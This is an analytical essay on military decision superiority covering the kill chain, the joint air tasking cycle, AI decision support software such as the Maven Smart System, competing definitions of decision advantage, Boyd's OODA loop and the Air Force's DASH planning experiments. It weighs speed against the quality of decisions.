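# Decision superiority in military command: speed, informed judgement and the limits of a faster sensing-to-action cycle

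## How a military command turns information into action

Decision superiority is the ability of a military command to make and carry out better decisions than an opponent, soon enough to affect the outcome. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence to pursue it, mainly by shortening the time between sensing something and acting on it. Whether a shorter time leads to better decisions depends on what people do in that time. They spend much of it on office work, such as reading reports, checking lists, matching aircraft to fuel tankers and waiting for approval.

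### Command, control and the levels of war

Command is a commander's authority over forces and responsibility for what they do. A commander exercises it largely by stating an intent, meaning what the operation must achieve, why, and within what limits. Control means directing units toward that intent, watching what happens, and adjusting the orders when events depart from the plan. For example, a general exercises command by ordering a division to hold a river crossing until Friday, and staff officers exercise control when they notice on Wednesday that the division is short of shells and reroute a convoy.

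Armed forces sort decisions into three levels, and the higher levels usually have more time to decide. At the tactical level, a crew, a ship or a battalion fights a particular enemy and has seconds to hours. At the operational level, a headquarters combines many such fights into a campaign and plans days ahead. At the strategic level, governments and their most senior commanders decide the war's aims and how much force to use, usually over weeks or months, though a missile warning can leave them only minutes.

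The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US manual on choosing and striking targets, includes a sample agenda that shows the operational rhythm of the board that coordinates strikes. The board reviews the last 24 hours, goes over operations for the next 24, and takes the commander's broad guidance for the next 72, but leaves today's battle to the people already fighting it.

Events at one level affect the others. Destroying a single headquarters is a tactical event, but it can leave several enemy units without orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn, however, that a mission can hit the right target at the right time and still achieve nothing that matters if nobody specified how the strike would serve the objective.

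### One strike, step by step

The sensing-to-action cycle is the series of steps from detecting something to acting on it and checking the result. It closely resembles the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of US Air Force colonel John Boyd. For strikes, the US military divides the cycle into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. The first four terms date from a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the US Air Force, who predicted that his service would be able to find and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

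Suppose a drone camera picks up a truck under some trees, and the truck may be a rocket launcher. This is the find step, and it yields only a candidate. In the fix step, analysts turn more sensors on the truck until they can identify it and locate it precisely enough to aim a weapon. They also estimate how long it will stay vulnerable, which sets the deadline for the remaining steps. In the track step, the staff keeps the launcher in view. If cloud or a tunnel breaks the track, the staff returns to the fix step, or sometimes to the find step.

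The decision comes in the target step. Officers check the launcher against the law of war, the rules of engagement (standing orders on when troops may use force) and the no-strike list of protected places. They estimate the harm to nearby civilians, choose a weapon and a way to deliver it, make sure no friendly unit is in the way, and request approval from whoever has the authority to give it. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, this can be the longest step because it has so many requirements.

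In the engage step, the headquarters confirms that the target is hostile and sends an order, which the crew must receive and understand before firing. In the assess step, staffs determine whether the weapon hit and whether the hit had the effect the commander wanted. A first look tends to show only whether the weapon hit, so staffs do not usually recommend a second strike based on it unless the first clearly missed.

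Real strikes are less orderly than this. One armed aircraft with good sensors can carry out most of the steps alone, and staffs in a hurry work on several steps at once. If the launcher is about to drive off, the whole process may have to be finished within minutes. US doctrine calls strikes outside the day's plan dynamic targeting. They can happen this quickly mostly because aircraft are already on call, everyone shares the same reference grids, and the commander has already announced which targets matter and how much risk to accept.

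Authority can also move down. The overall commander may delegate approval of urgent strikes to the air commander, who may delegate it to the director of the air operations centre or the chief of its combat operations division. In principle, whoever has the best information should decide. For some sensitive targets, the authority sits above the overall commander, however urgent the strike. The U.S. Air Force worries that staff caught up in the daily rhythm can slide into "blind target servicing, unguided by strategy".

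### Planning a day of strikes

A whole air campaign can't be run that way, because only a small number of aircraft stand ready for urgent targets. Planned strikes go through a slower procedure, the joint air tasking cycle, which takes 72 hours to turn a commander's guidance into a daily order for every aircraft. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists the stages with their nominal hours.

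| Stage | Hours before the flying day | What planners do | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Turn the commander's guidance into direction for the air forces | Air Operations Directive |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Propose, check and rank targets | Prioritised target list |
| Weaponeering and allocation | 48 to 18 | Choose weapons for each target, then share out aircraft, crews and tankers | Master Air Attack Plan |
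| Order production | 18 to 12 | Write out call signs, radio frequencies, routes and refuelling times | Air Tasking Order |
| Execution | 0 (lasts 24 hours) | Fly the missions and adapt to events | Flights and mission reports |
| Assessment | During and after | Work out what the strikes achieved | Damage assessments for the next target list |

The order is ready twelve hours before the flying day starts, which gives squadrons time to plan their own flights. Each order covers one day, so a new cycle has to begin every day. The U.S. Air Force expects about five orders to be in progress at once: yesterday's being assessed, today's being carried out, and three more at different stages of planning. The Air Force itself puts the planning horizon at 72 to 96 hours.

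The cycle takes 72 hours because every choice requires others. A target needs a weapon, the weapon needs an aircraft that can carry it past the air defences, and the aircraft needs a crew, a tanker in the right place, a radio frequency and perhaps an escort and a jammer. With hundreds of targets in a cycle, moving one means moving many others, and planners lock the target list 36 hours ahead. The 72-hour cycle dates from the Vietnam War. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two CSET authors watched General Tommy Franks, the American commander, repeatedly grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen targets that planners already had on file.

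In recent practice, staffs have done most of their work on the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. Separate headquarters often keep their own copies because classification rules and poor connections prevent them from sharing one file. If one headquarters moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list while another works from an older copy, the mismatch can lead to harm to civilians or even friendly troops, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out.

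### What decision support software does

An AI decision support system is software that uses AI to gather data, describe a situation or propose options, leaving the formal decision to a person. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates decision support software to the 1970s, when it relied heavily on complex decision trees. Developers now train such software on large amounts of data instead of writing all its rules by hand.

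Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, who found no clean definition in the literature, describe these systems by six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface. In artillery, for example, the software ingests sensor reports, imagery, weather, unit positions, ammunition stocks, chat messages and social media, and connects them in one knowledge base that it keeps up to date. It then uses that knowledge base to generate information suited to each person's job. An artillery officer at a corps headquarters gets a ranking of likely threats and the units best able to fire at them, and a supply planner gets the units most likely to run out of shells.

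The enable function lets users build their own displays and rearrange the workflow, for instance to run two checks at the same time instead of one after the other. Once someone has decided, the software automatically writes the order in the correct format and sends it to the right battery. It also shares the knowledge base with other headquarters, filtering out what each recipient is not allowed to see. It connects to older systems, such as the one the US Army and Marine Corps use to control artillery fire, so that nobody has to retype a target's coordinates.

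Most of this is useful infrastructure for moving information, but software that generates insights also begins to shape what a commander believes. Another review from CSET distinguishes predictions that rest on physical laws, such as where a shell will land, from predictions about human beings, such as what the enemy will do next. Accurate models do not exist for the second kind, yet a screen can show both as if they were equally certain.

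### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system of this kind is the Maven Smart System, which the US company Palantir supplies to the Department of Defense. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes this platform from the wider Pentagon programme called Maven. The programme includes software for recognising targets automatically, and the platform draws on that software and many other feeds.

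CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes the Army's version of the Maven Smart System. Users work largely from a map that shows friendly forces and targets, and computer vision helps soldiers pick out military objects in incoming imagery. A soldier can select a target and start a request that goes up the chain of command for approval, and damage reports are later added to the same data store. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the feeds have since expanded to include troop records, logistics and the state of supply chains. Several senior headquarters now brief their generals from the live display instead of slides.

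The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps had made it central to its targeting, and the much-repeated claim that 20 people could now do the work of 2,000 comes from the corps's use of it. According to Albon (2024), in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, a five-year contract in May 2024 opened the software to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in a region or for a function such as transport. By early 2026 every combatant command had licences.

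The number of Maven Smart System users rose from about 20,000 in May 2025 to about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September 2026. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, for the last two figures. Palantir has claimed that the number doubles every six months. That rate fits the first increase well and is a little fast for the second, though all the figures are round numbers.

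Mazol linked the latest jump to Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 US campaign against Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credits Maven with helping to strike 13,000 targets there in 38 days, or about 340 a day. These figures measure output, not how many of the targets were the right ones to hit.

*Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that, by Stanley's count, Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered the department to make it a programme of record, meaning an established programme with its own funding, by the end of the fiscal year. Since 1 October the Marine Corps has made accounts available to authorised personnel at every echelon. Poland signed a contract for the software in November, according to *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making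 with AI* (Adamowski, 2026).

NATO's own version of the Maven Smart System reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June 2026, according to the Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026), and has security clearance for the alliance's classified network. The milestone means that the software met the requirements of NATO's operational command, but the rollout to subordinate headquarters was still to be completed.

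More than 10,000 people use the NATO version, which runs on the alliance's own servers, according to SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*. Besides speeding up work, such software can help enforce restrictions on how information is used. If a country supplies an image on condition that nobody uses it for targeting, staff can attach a tag that keeps it out of the targeting workflow. Previously, people had to remember the restriction.

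### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Maven is not an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has switched it on. Wood and colleagues put the two in separate classes and argue that a criticism of one kind of system will not always apply to another. A ranked list on a screen and a drone that picks its own target in the last mile, after losing its radio link, each raise problems that the other does not.

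Since the 1980s, the American air defence systems Patriot, on land, and Aegis, at sea, have had a mode in which they fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. Operators decide to turn this mode on before any particular target appears, and their decision covers whatever then arrives. With Maven, the software passes the target data and the fire order to the guns only after a person approves.

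Software that can send an order straight to a battery may leave a single human action between seeing a target on the operational picture and firing on it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, head of AI in NATO's Maven task force, told SIGNAL Media that machines must communicate directly with one another and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the course of a fight that is going badly. Lubecke was describing where land warfare is heading, not how NATO approves strikes today, but this would be a much looser role for the human than approving each target.

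## What decision superiority means

The Pentagon was promising decision superiority twenty years before the XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven. *Joint Vision 2020*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2000 statement of what American forces should look like two decades later, defined it as "better decisions arrived at and implemented faster than an opponent can react". For peacekeeping or disaster relief, where there may be no opponent, it called only for a tempo that lets the force shape the situation or keep up with it.

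The speed in this definition is relative. A decision can take a week and still qualify if the opponent needs longer to respond.

The Joint Chiefs distinguished decision superiority from information superiority, which means having more accurate and timely information than an opponent, whether or not anyone uses it well. They defined information superiority as the ability to collect, process and distribute information without interruption while exploiting or denying the enemy's ability to do the same. "Decision superiority does not automatically result from information superiority," they wrote. Decisions also depend on the commander's experience and judgement, the staff's expertise and the headquarters' procedures, and the systems that carry the information add confusion of their own.

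In the document, the Joint Chiefs expected rivals to buy much of the same technology and concluded that the American advantage would have to come from people, training and organisation. This is more cautious than the reading in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Visions* (2000), which said the whole document rested on America keeping and widening its technological lead.

### From networks to kill chains

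That caution fit poorly with network-centric warfare, the military fashion of the time. Its proponents held that a force whose scattered units share data over a network will beat one whose units don't. The Pentagon wanted to measure this effect, and RAND's *Exploring Information Superiority* (2004) contains a mathematical framework for part of that measurement. The working group that RAND had joined was tracing a chain from the quality of information to the outcome of the mission. The chain ran through awareness, shared awareness, collaboration and synchronisation, but included no step for deciding.

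The later project, joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), was a plan to connect the sensors and weapons of every US service. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, who had led the defense of the American homeland as head of US Northern Command, wrote in *Decision Superiority Through Joint All-Domain Command and Control* that its purpose was decision superiority. He wanted decisions to be both faster and better.

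Others dropped the second half. In *Making Joint All Domain Command and Control a Reality*, the retired Air Force general David Deptula (2022) defines decision superiority as the ability to take in, analyse and act on information more rapidly than an adversary. He also expects the quality of operations to improve, but a commander who consistently made wrong decisions faster than an adversary would still meet his definition. Another essay in War on the Rocks argues that the Pentagon reduced the idea to one use, closing kill chains, and so modernised control when the harder problem was command.

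Official usage in 2026 still varies in how much it emphasizes speed. In its AI strategy, the Department of the Air Force (2026) attributes the country's advantage to "the speed and quality of our decisions". In the press release *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*, the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, promises AI systems that will "guarantee decision superiority". Under Secretary Emil Michael adds in the release that "speed defines victory in the AI era", though he was talking mainly about how fast the department adopts new technology.

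The newest definition, from the National Defense University, is in *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026). It requires quality and speed, and adds that a decision must keep up with a situation that changes while the staff works on it. The paper is about contests over what people believe, but a staff dealing with a moving rocket launcher faces the same problem.

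### Decision advantage and decision dominance

Officials often use "decision advantage" as a synonym. The Air Force's April 2026 strategy uses "decision superiority", but the press office changed it to "decision advantage" in the announcement (U.S. Space Force, *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance*).

Since November 2021, Air Force doctrine has defined decision advantage as the product of situational understanding and the ability to exchange information and to make and communicate decisions, "by maintaining advantages in all domains". Brian Price (2024), in *Decision Advantage and Initiative*, likes the emphasis on understanding but doubts that any force can stay ahead in every domain at once. He mainly objects that the definition ends with communicating the decision, when the advantage comes from the action that follows.

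Price, who teaches at the Air Force's staff college, would therefore tie decision advantage to seizing or keeping the initiative. He defines initiative as the power, gained by timely decision and action, to move freely while narrowing the opponent's options. A chess player who has to make one move but wants to make another has lost the initiative. At any time, either one side or neither holds it, and a commander can wrongly believe he does.

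Planners have long argued over whether decision advantage is a condition or a process. Price thinks it has to be both, because superior understanding is useless without a procedure that turns it into orders. His students practise one such procedure, the decision support matrix. Before an operation, they write down the decisions they expect to face, the information each one needs and the risks, so that the commander can choose quickly when the information arrives.

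Price is right that an order nobody carries out is worth nothing. But including initiative in the definition confuses the quality of a decision with the balance of forces. An outnumbered commander might choose the best available line of retreat and get every unit across the river in time, yet spend the whole week reacting to the enemy. By his definition, she has no decision advantage. It seems more useful to judge decisions separately from initiative, and to treat initiative as something good decisions often win.

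The Army's term is decision dominance. In March 2021, General John Murray, then head of Army Futures Command (not the John Murray at the National Defense University), offered what he called a "developing definition", under which a commander can "sense, understand, decide, act, and assess faster and more effectively than any adversary". According to Breaking Defense's *Army's New Aim Is 'Decision Dominance'* (2021), the Army's chief of staff, General James McConville, illustrated the benefits of speed with an exercise in which troops engaged targets in tens of seconds instead of tens of minutes. The phrase was already at least 17 years old, since it appears in the abstract of the RAND study.

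Murray's definition includes effectiveness and usefully adds assessment, which the Joint Chiefs had left out of theirs. A later Army account focuses almost entirely on speed. In the Association of the United States Army's *Army Seeks 'Decision Dominance' Over Fast-Moving Enemy*, Lieutenant General Joe Ryan calls completing the loop faster than the adversary "perhaps the most important thing" at the tactical, operational and even strategic levels. "Dominance" also suggests a wide and lasting advantage, whereas the Joint Chiefs had called even information superiority transitory.

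### Four conditions

A definition is only useful if someone can hold it up against a particular decision and get an answer. Decision superiority breaks down into four conditions:

- The decision is sound, given what the command knew or could have found out in the time available.
- It comes in time, relative to what the opponent is doing.
- Subordinates actually carry it out.
- It serves the purpose that political leaders and higher commanders have authorised.

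These conditions describe a good decision, but superiority also requires a comparison. In *Living With Fog and Friction*, Colonel Mike Pietrucha (2016), a sharp critic of this vocabulary, asks of superior decision speed, "superior to what?" Opposing commands don't face the same choices. A command executing a prepared plan has already made most of its decisions, so its decision cycle looks very fast, but it may be unable to cope with a surprise. Comparing the two sides' cycle times therefore reveals little. It is more useful to compare how often each side meets the four conditions on the decisions it faces.

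In the earlier example, a truck under the trees may be a rocket launcher. It will stay put for at least half an hour, and a second drone can inspect it within ten minutes, but the headquarters approves a strike in two. The truck turns out to carry drilling equipment. This decision was fast and wrong, and it fails the first condition because the staff could have learned the truth with twenty minutes to spare. If the crew had instead appeared to be three minutes from firing, there would have been no time for a second look, and a strike on strong but incomplete evidence might have been sound even if the truck later proved harmless.

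A decision can also be right but come too late. In spring 2020, O'Shaughnessy was running the military's support for the American response to COVID-19, and his staff collected reports up the chain of command in Excel and PowerPoint. The work took hundreds of hours and produced reports "too stale to be useful". Knowing where medics were last week, however carefully analysed, doesn't help a commander decide where to send them today. Pietrucha points out that a commander can also decide instantly and still lose if the steps before or after the decision are slow, for instance when a centralised headquarters takes too long to pass on the order.

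Waiting can be the better decision. Suppose a division is defending a river with two crossings and has one brigade in reserve. The brigade needs four hours to reach either crossing, and the attacker needs ten hours to get its main force over. If the commander sends the brigade at the first report of boats, there may be an even chance that the boats are a feint and the brigade ends up at the wrong crossing. If she waits, she has up to six hours to see where the enemy commits its bridging equipment before she has to send the brigade.

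This commander is doing well on the four conditions, provided she knows when the six hours end, even though she is losing for those six hours if only speed counts. Without that deadline, her waiting would be indecision, and Murray and colleagues warn that a command which slows down to stay in step with events may miss its chance to act. Price also allows for this kind of waiting, since in his account a side can drive the action by inviting the opponent to move as well as by forcing it to.

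Faster staff work helps her wait longer. If better planning cut the brigade's journey to two hours, she could watch for eight hours. Price quotes a developer at US Northern Command who recommended new software on similar grounds, saying that earlier warning gives people more time and options.

Suppose two armies both cut the time from spotting a launcher to hitting it from 60 minutes to 20. Neither gains a speed advantage over the other, so any remaining edge must come from the quality of their choices. But both have less time to decide, because the drone still needs ten minutes for its second look, which now takes up half the available time instead of a sixth. White (2026), in *Untying the OODA Loop*, warns that when both sides automate their responses, their algorithms can also react to each other and produce a runaway crisis that neither government chose.

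When both sides speed up equally, their gains don't always cancel out, because some events still take the same amount of time. A missile already in the air takes as long to arrive as before, so a faster warning system gives its target more time to respond, whatever systems the attacker has bought.

The fourth condition can fail even when everything else has gone well. For example, a crew might correctly identify a launcher, hit it in time and destroy it, but do so an hour after the government agreed to a ceasefire. The same can happen on the scale of a war. Price remarks that even perfectly executed operations may fail under a flawed strategy, and that this is arguably what happened in Afghanistan.

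### Why a good outcome does not prove a good decision

Suppose a commander orders a strike whenever analysts put the probability that a truck is a real launcher at 60%, even when the truck is not about to leave and a ten-minute check would settle the question. About six strikes in ten will hit a launcher, so reviewers who look only at results will praise six of the decisions and condemn four, although the commander made the same mistake every time. A commander who acts on a probability of 90%, with no time to check further, will be wrong about once in ten attempts without having decided badly.

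Pietrucha compares combat to gambling and wants armed forces to rely "on the gamblers, not the dice", which requires some way to distinguish skill from luck.

O'Shaughnessy's article contains an example of the difficulty. On 14 April 2020 his staff briefed him on a model that predicted an outbreak of COVID-19 around Stamford, Connecticut, and he sent extra medical teams there. He reports 412 new cases on 19 April and a figure of 2,109 by 22 April, and calls the model prescient. Sending the teams may well have been a good decision, but one correct forecast is weak evidence for the model, especially when the city is a commuter city near New York, which was then at the heart of the outbreak. Judging the model would require knowing where else it predicted outbreaks that didn't happen, and which outbreaks it missed.

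A fairer review would start from a record, made at the time of the decision, of what the staff knew, which alternatives they considered, how confident they were, how much time they thought they had, and what they were trying to achieve. Reviewers would grade the decision from that record before learning how it turned out.

Over many decisions, they could also check whether the staff's confidence was justified. If analysts are 90% confident that each of 50 trucks is a launcher, about 45 should turn out to be launchers. Chance could easily bring that down to 42 or 43, but 35 would mean the analysts are overconfident. The check works only if someone later finds out what each truck was, and a first damage report seldom settles that. The check also misses launchers that nobody flagged.

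Average cycle length is a poor measure of timing, since the two-minute approval of the strike on the drilling truck would score well on it. Better measures would be how much of the available time remained when the action took effect and how often the staff used spare time to check. For execution, reviewers can count the orders that reached the right unit and led to the intended action.

The Pentagon's current measures mostly cover speed and usage. In the Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and ordered officials to track how quickly his priority AI projects reach users and how long their operational cycles take. He also asked for figures on usage and "mission impact". Only mission impact could capture the quality of decisions, and only if someone defines it that way. A month later, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the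 Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) recommended metrics for decision quality and for commanders' ability to control escalation.

### Is it only a slogan?

When the Army announced decision dominance in 2021, the reporter Sydney Freedberg asked General Murray whether it was a lot like the Future Combat System. The Army had promised that programme would let commanders "see first, understand first, act first, and finish decisively", but it was cancelled in 2009. Murray replied that he had studied the failure. The Army had fixed its requirements before it understood the technology, he said, and this time it would experiment first. His answer is sensible about procurement, but it leaves open whether "decision dominance" means anything.

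The more serious objection is that nobody could prove a claim of decision superiority false. Deptula writes that "victory goes to the side with the decision advantage", and credits decision superiority for the British victory over a larger German air force in 1940. If historians work out who had the advantage by looking at who won, no battle could count against his claim. Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, made a claim that is similarly hard to disprove when he wrote in the 2026 strategy that leadership in innovation "has guaranteed our decision superiority".

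The best reply is that people can make the claim specific before testing it. Two comparable staffs could go through the same exercise, one with the new software and one without, against an opposing team that is free to deceive them. The umpires would know which trucks are launchers. The claim might be that the staff with the software will find more of the launchers, strike fewer of the other trucks and more often act before the launchers move. This prediction is worth testing because it could easily fail.

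In C4ISRNET's *How the Pentagon knows when JADC2 innovations are working*, Brigadier General Jeffery Valenzia of the Air Force says there are "very specific measures" of whether the effort is making progress. In *Air Force plans to add ‘science’ to the ‘art’ of war*, Brown describes a model of decision advantage that the Air Force has built to find where commanders could decide better and faster. But *Defense Command and Control* (2025), by Congress's auditor, the GAO, found that six years into the programme, the services were pursuing their projects largely in isolation and "without clear goals".

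Exercises can test decision superiority in particular tasks, such as finding launchers. They are less useful for testing the claim that one country's forces as a whole have decision superiority over another's. Nobody can fight the same war twice, with and without the software, and the enemy's records of what it knew and when it decided usually stay closed until long after the war. Before a war, such a claim is a forecast based on exercises, and its value depends on how closely the opposing team resembled the real enemy.

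## The case for deciding faster, and the tests of it

The argument for speeding up military decisions with AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Situations in war change while a headquarters is still working out what to do about them.
2. The side that completes its sensing-to-action cycle sooner changes the situation first, which leaves the other side acting on a picture that is out of date.
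3. AI shortens the cycle.
4. So AI gives an advantage to the side that makes better use of it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The classic statement of the second is in *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of the U.S. Marine Corps' manual on command. The Marine Corps argues that whoever goes through the cycle faster gains "an ever-increasing advantage with each cycle", and that even a small difference in speed can soon decide a fight if a commander exploits it repeatedly.

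Suppose Red takes 60 minutes to spot something, plan and act, and Blue takes 20. At noon Red sees a Blue battalion at a bridge and starts preparing an artillery strike on it. By 12:20 the battalion has moved to a wood, and by 12:40 to a village from which it can attack Red's supply road. Red's plan was correct for what it saw at noon, but its shells land at one o'clock on a bridge the battalion left at least 40 minutes earlier.

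But the example doesn't show that Blue's advantage grows. In its tenth cycle Red will still be acting on information an hour old, as it was in its first. The advantage grows only if Blue's moves also slow Red down, for instance by destroying its radios or forcing its staff to abandon half-finished plans, or if Red's losses add up. Blue's moves also have to matter to Red. If Red only wants to hold a town ten kilometres away, it can ignore the battalion's moves between the bridge and the wood.

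The U.S. Marine Corps accepts much of this. It expects commanders to wait when the situation calls for it, and wants "meaningful action" as well as rapid action.

### Boyd's loop and the popular version

The second premise goes back to John Boyd, a fighter pilot who became a theorist. While he was working on the YF-16, the prototype of the F-16 fighter, calculations based on his theory of aircraft performance favoured a rival, the YF-17, but test pilots kept reporting that the YF-16 was better. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences' *Boyd and Manoeuvre Warfare*, Boyd concluded that what counted was how fast an aircraft could lose and regain energy, because that let its pilot switch quickly from one manoeuvre to another.

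He called these switches fast transients, and spent much of his retirement extending the idea from aircraft to armies. He never wrote a book, but the Air Force's university press published his briefing slides as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018). In one slide, he advises that to win, a force should keep up "a faster tempo or rhythm" than its enemy or, ideally, get inside the enemy's OODA loop. The enemy would then be unable to form a mental picture that matched events, and would become confused. Boyd wanted to compress his own side's time and stretch out the enemy's, which is the extra condition that makes an advantage grow.

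His first examples were the German attack on France in 1940, the American F-86 fighter against the MiG-15 in Korea, and an Israeli raid in 1976. The quicker side won in all three. These examples illustrate the theory well, but a test of it would also need to include cases where the quicker side lost.

In later slides Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop". By orientation he meant the experience, culture and inherited tendencies through which people make sense of what they see. It shapes what they look for, which options occur to them and how they act. In the image of the truck under the trees, a staff that has spent a month finding rocket launchers disguised as commercial lorries is likely to see a launcher, while a staff that has spent the month next to an oil field is likely to see a drilling rig. Looking faster would not help either staff see better, and a staff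 with the wrong orientation that halves its cycle time can end up making the same mistake twice as often.

Boyd drew the loop only near the end of his life. Orientation dominates his drawing, and feedback arrows connect the steps, so the drawing is not a circle and one step need not finish before the next begins. One arrow runs straight from orientation to action, bypassing the decision. For example, a tank crew that sees a flash in a tree line may reverse behind a ridge before anyone gives an order, because training has already linked the flash to that response. Boyd also labelled action as a test, as Lieutenant Colonel Dave Lyle points out in Armed Forces Journal's *Looped back in* (2011), and some actions are worth taking mainly for what they reveal.

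In *Science, Strategy and War*, Osinga (2007) set out to correct the popular view of Boyd's OODA loop, that it is a circle of four steps and whoever gets round it fastest wins. In passages from the book collected in TaoSecurity's *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (2015), he treats the emphasis on speed as the first misconception about the loop.

The British officer Jim Storr treated the OODA loop as a literal circle. A division needs at least 12 hours to plan an operation and about 24 to carry it out, so one trip round the loop should take 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr argued that armies observe, orient and act continuously and decide only now and then, and he concluded that "there is no OODA loop". Richards (2020), in *Boyd's OODA Loop*, quotes him at length and agrees with him about the circle. Storr's description of what armies do is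 close to Boyd's own drawing of the loop.

Richards overcorrects when he writes that Boyd never claimed a decisive advantage for going through any loop more quickly. Boyd comes very close to claiming this in his slide about a faster tempo. But speed was only one of his means of disorienting an enemy. He also wanted forces to act more inconspicuously and more irregularly, and Grant Hammond, who edited the slides, includes knowing when to slow down among them.

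The richer theory is harder to test than the popular one. *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on Slightly East of New, a blog about Boyd's ideas, describes a case in which side B has the faster loops but side A has the better orientation and controls the pace. The essay argues that Boyd would have said A had the quicker loop. But if "quicker" means "in control", the quicker side is in control by definition, and no battle could show otherwise.

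The OODA loop matters for AI because, according to *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, it underpins the Pentagon's plan to connect every service's sensors and weapons. White describes current systems as merging observation and orientation into a single act of machine recognition. A reader replied beneath his essay that this doesn't speed up orientation and may bypass it. The objection is reasonable. Software that gives a commander a labelled map in two seconds greatly speeds up observation, but it helps the commander understand the enemy sooner only if the labels rest on a sound idea of how that enemy behaves.

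### Where speed decides

Speed helps most when the deadline is short, the right response is already known and waiting would reveal little. Missile defence is the clearest case. An anti-ship missile flying just below the speed of sound covers a kilometre in about three and a half seconds, so a ship that first detects it 25 kilometres away has less than 90 seconds. Nothing the crew could learn in the second minute would justify waiting through it. This is why the Phalanx gun, which protects ships at close range, and Israel's Iron Dome can predict where a threat will be and fire automatically, as Aegis does. White calls this pattern "predict-act".

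Counter-battery fire, which means shelling the guns that have just shelled you, has a similar time limit. A radar tracks the incoming shells and calculates where they came from. If the enemy crew needs three minutes to pack up and drive away, and the return shells take one minute to arrive, that leaves two minutes for everything else. If approval alone takes three minutes, the shells will land after the crew has left. The same is true of a rocket launcher that is about to leave, provided the staff has already identified it.

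The case for deciding faster gets weaker as the time available grows and the right response becomes less obvious. Richards notes that insurgents often slow a war down on purpose, because they can build up a better position while a foreign army waits for something to hit. In an Armed Forces Journal essay published ten years into the war in Afghanistan, Lyle accepted fast decision loops for tactics but complained that much of the defence community had made paralysing the enemy the goal of war. He argued that strategists often have to force themselves to think more slowly to see how a situation is unfolding.

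A side that wants to finish early may do better by deciding later. Richards cites a 1995 paper on car design with the subtitle "How delaying decisions can make better cars faster". A car company could shorten the whole project by making decisions it would not have to reopen. Staff work is similar. If a hurried plan takes four hours but half of such plans fail and have to be redone, a usable plan takes eight hours on average. If a careful plan takes seven hours and one in twenty fails, the average is less than seven and a half hours.

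### The Air Force's planning sprints

The third premise, that AI shortens the cycle, is the easiest to test. The US Air Force tested part of it in 2025 with a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Programmers had a week or two to build a planning tool, and the Air Force then compared results with and without it. The Air Force reported a sevenfold gain in speed in DASH-1. Breaking Defense reported that Colonel Christopher Cannon, who was running the programme, said the machines did about as well as people on errors, which he called "not bad for a week's worth of coding".

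DASH-2, held in Las Vegas that summer, covered one task, choosing the best available weapon to destroy an identified target. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), six companies and one Air Force team watched crews do the job unaided, then built and adjusted their software. In the final demonstrations, unaided crews competed on speed, quantity and quality against crews using the software. The software made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the unaided crews. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem.

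Major General Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, gave different figures that September. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says that people produced three courses of action, or worked-out options for carrying out a task, in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in roughly eight seconds. By these numbers, the software finished about 120 times sooner with about three times as many options, which is about 400 times as many options per minute. The official figure of 30 matches none of these ratios, and the department did not explain how it calculated that figure.

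Claude also said that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reports his example of a weapon with an infrared seeker proposed for a cloudy day. An officer could easily miss such a mistake, because the aircraft, weapon and target all look sensible unless they are checked against the forecast. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and expected later versions to do better.

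The U.S. Department of War had announced that the software's accuracy was on par with people's. That is consistent with Claude's remark if the people also made many mistakes, but the announcement gave no overall score for either. In one case it described, 70% of the software's recommendations were valid, and a single change to an algorithm would have raised that share to more than 90%. At a 70% rate, three in ten options are unusable, and someone has to identify them.

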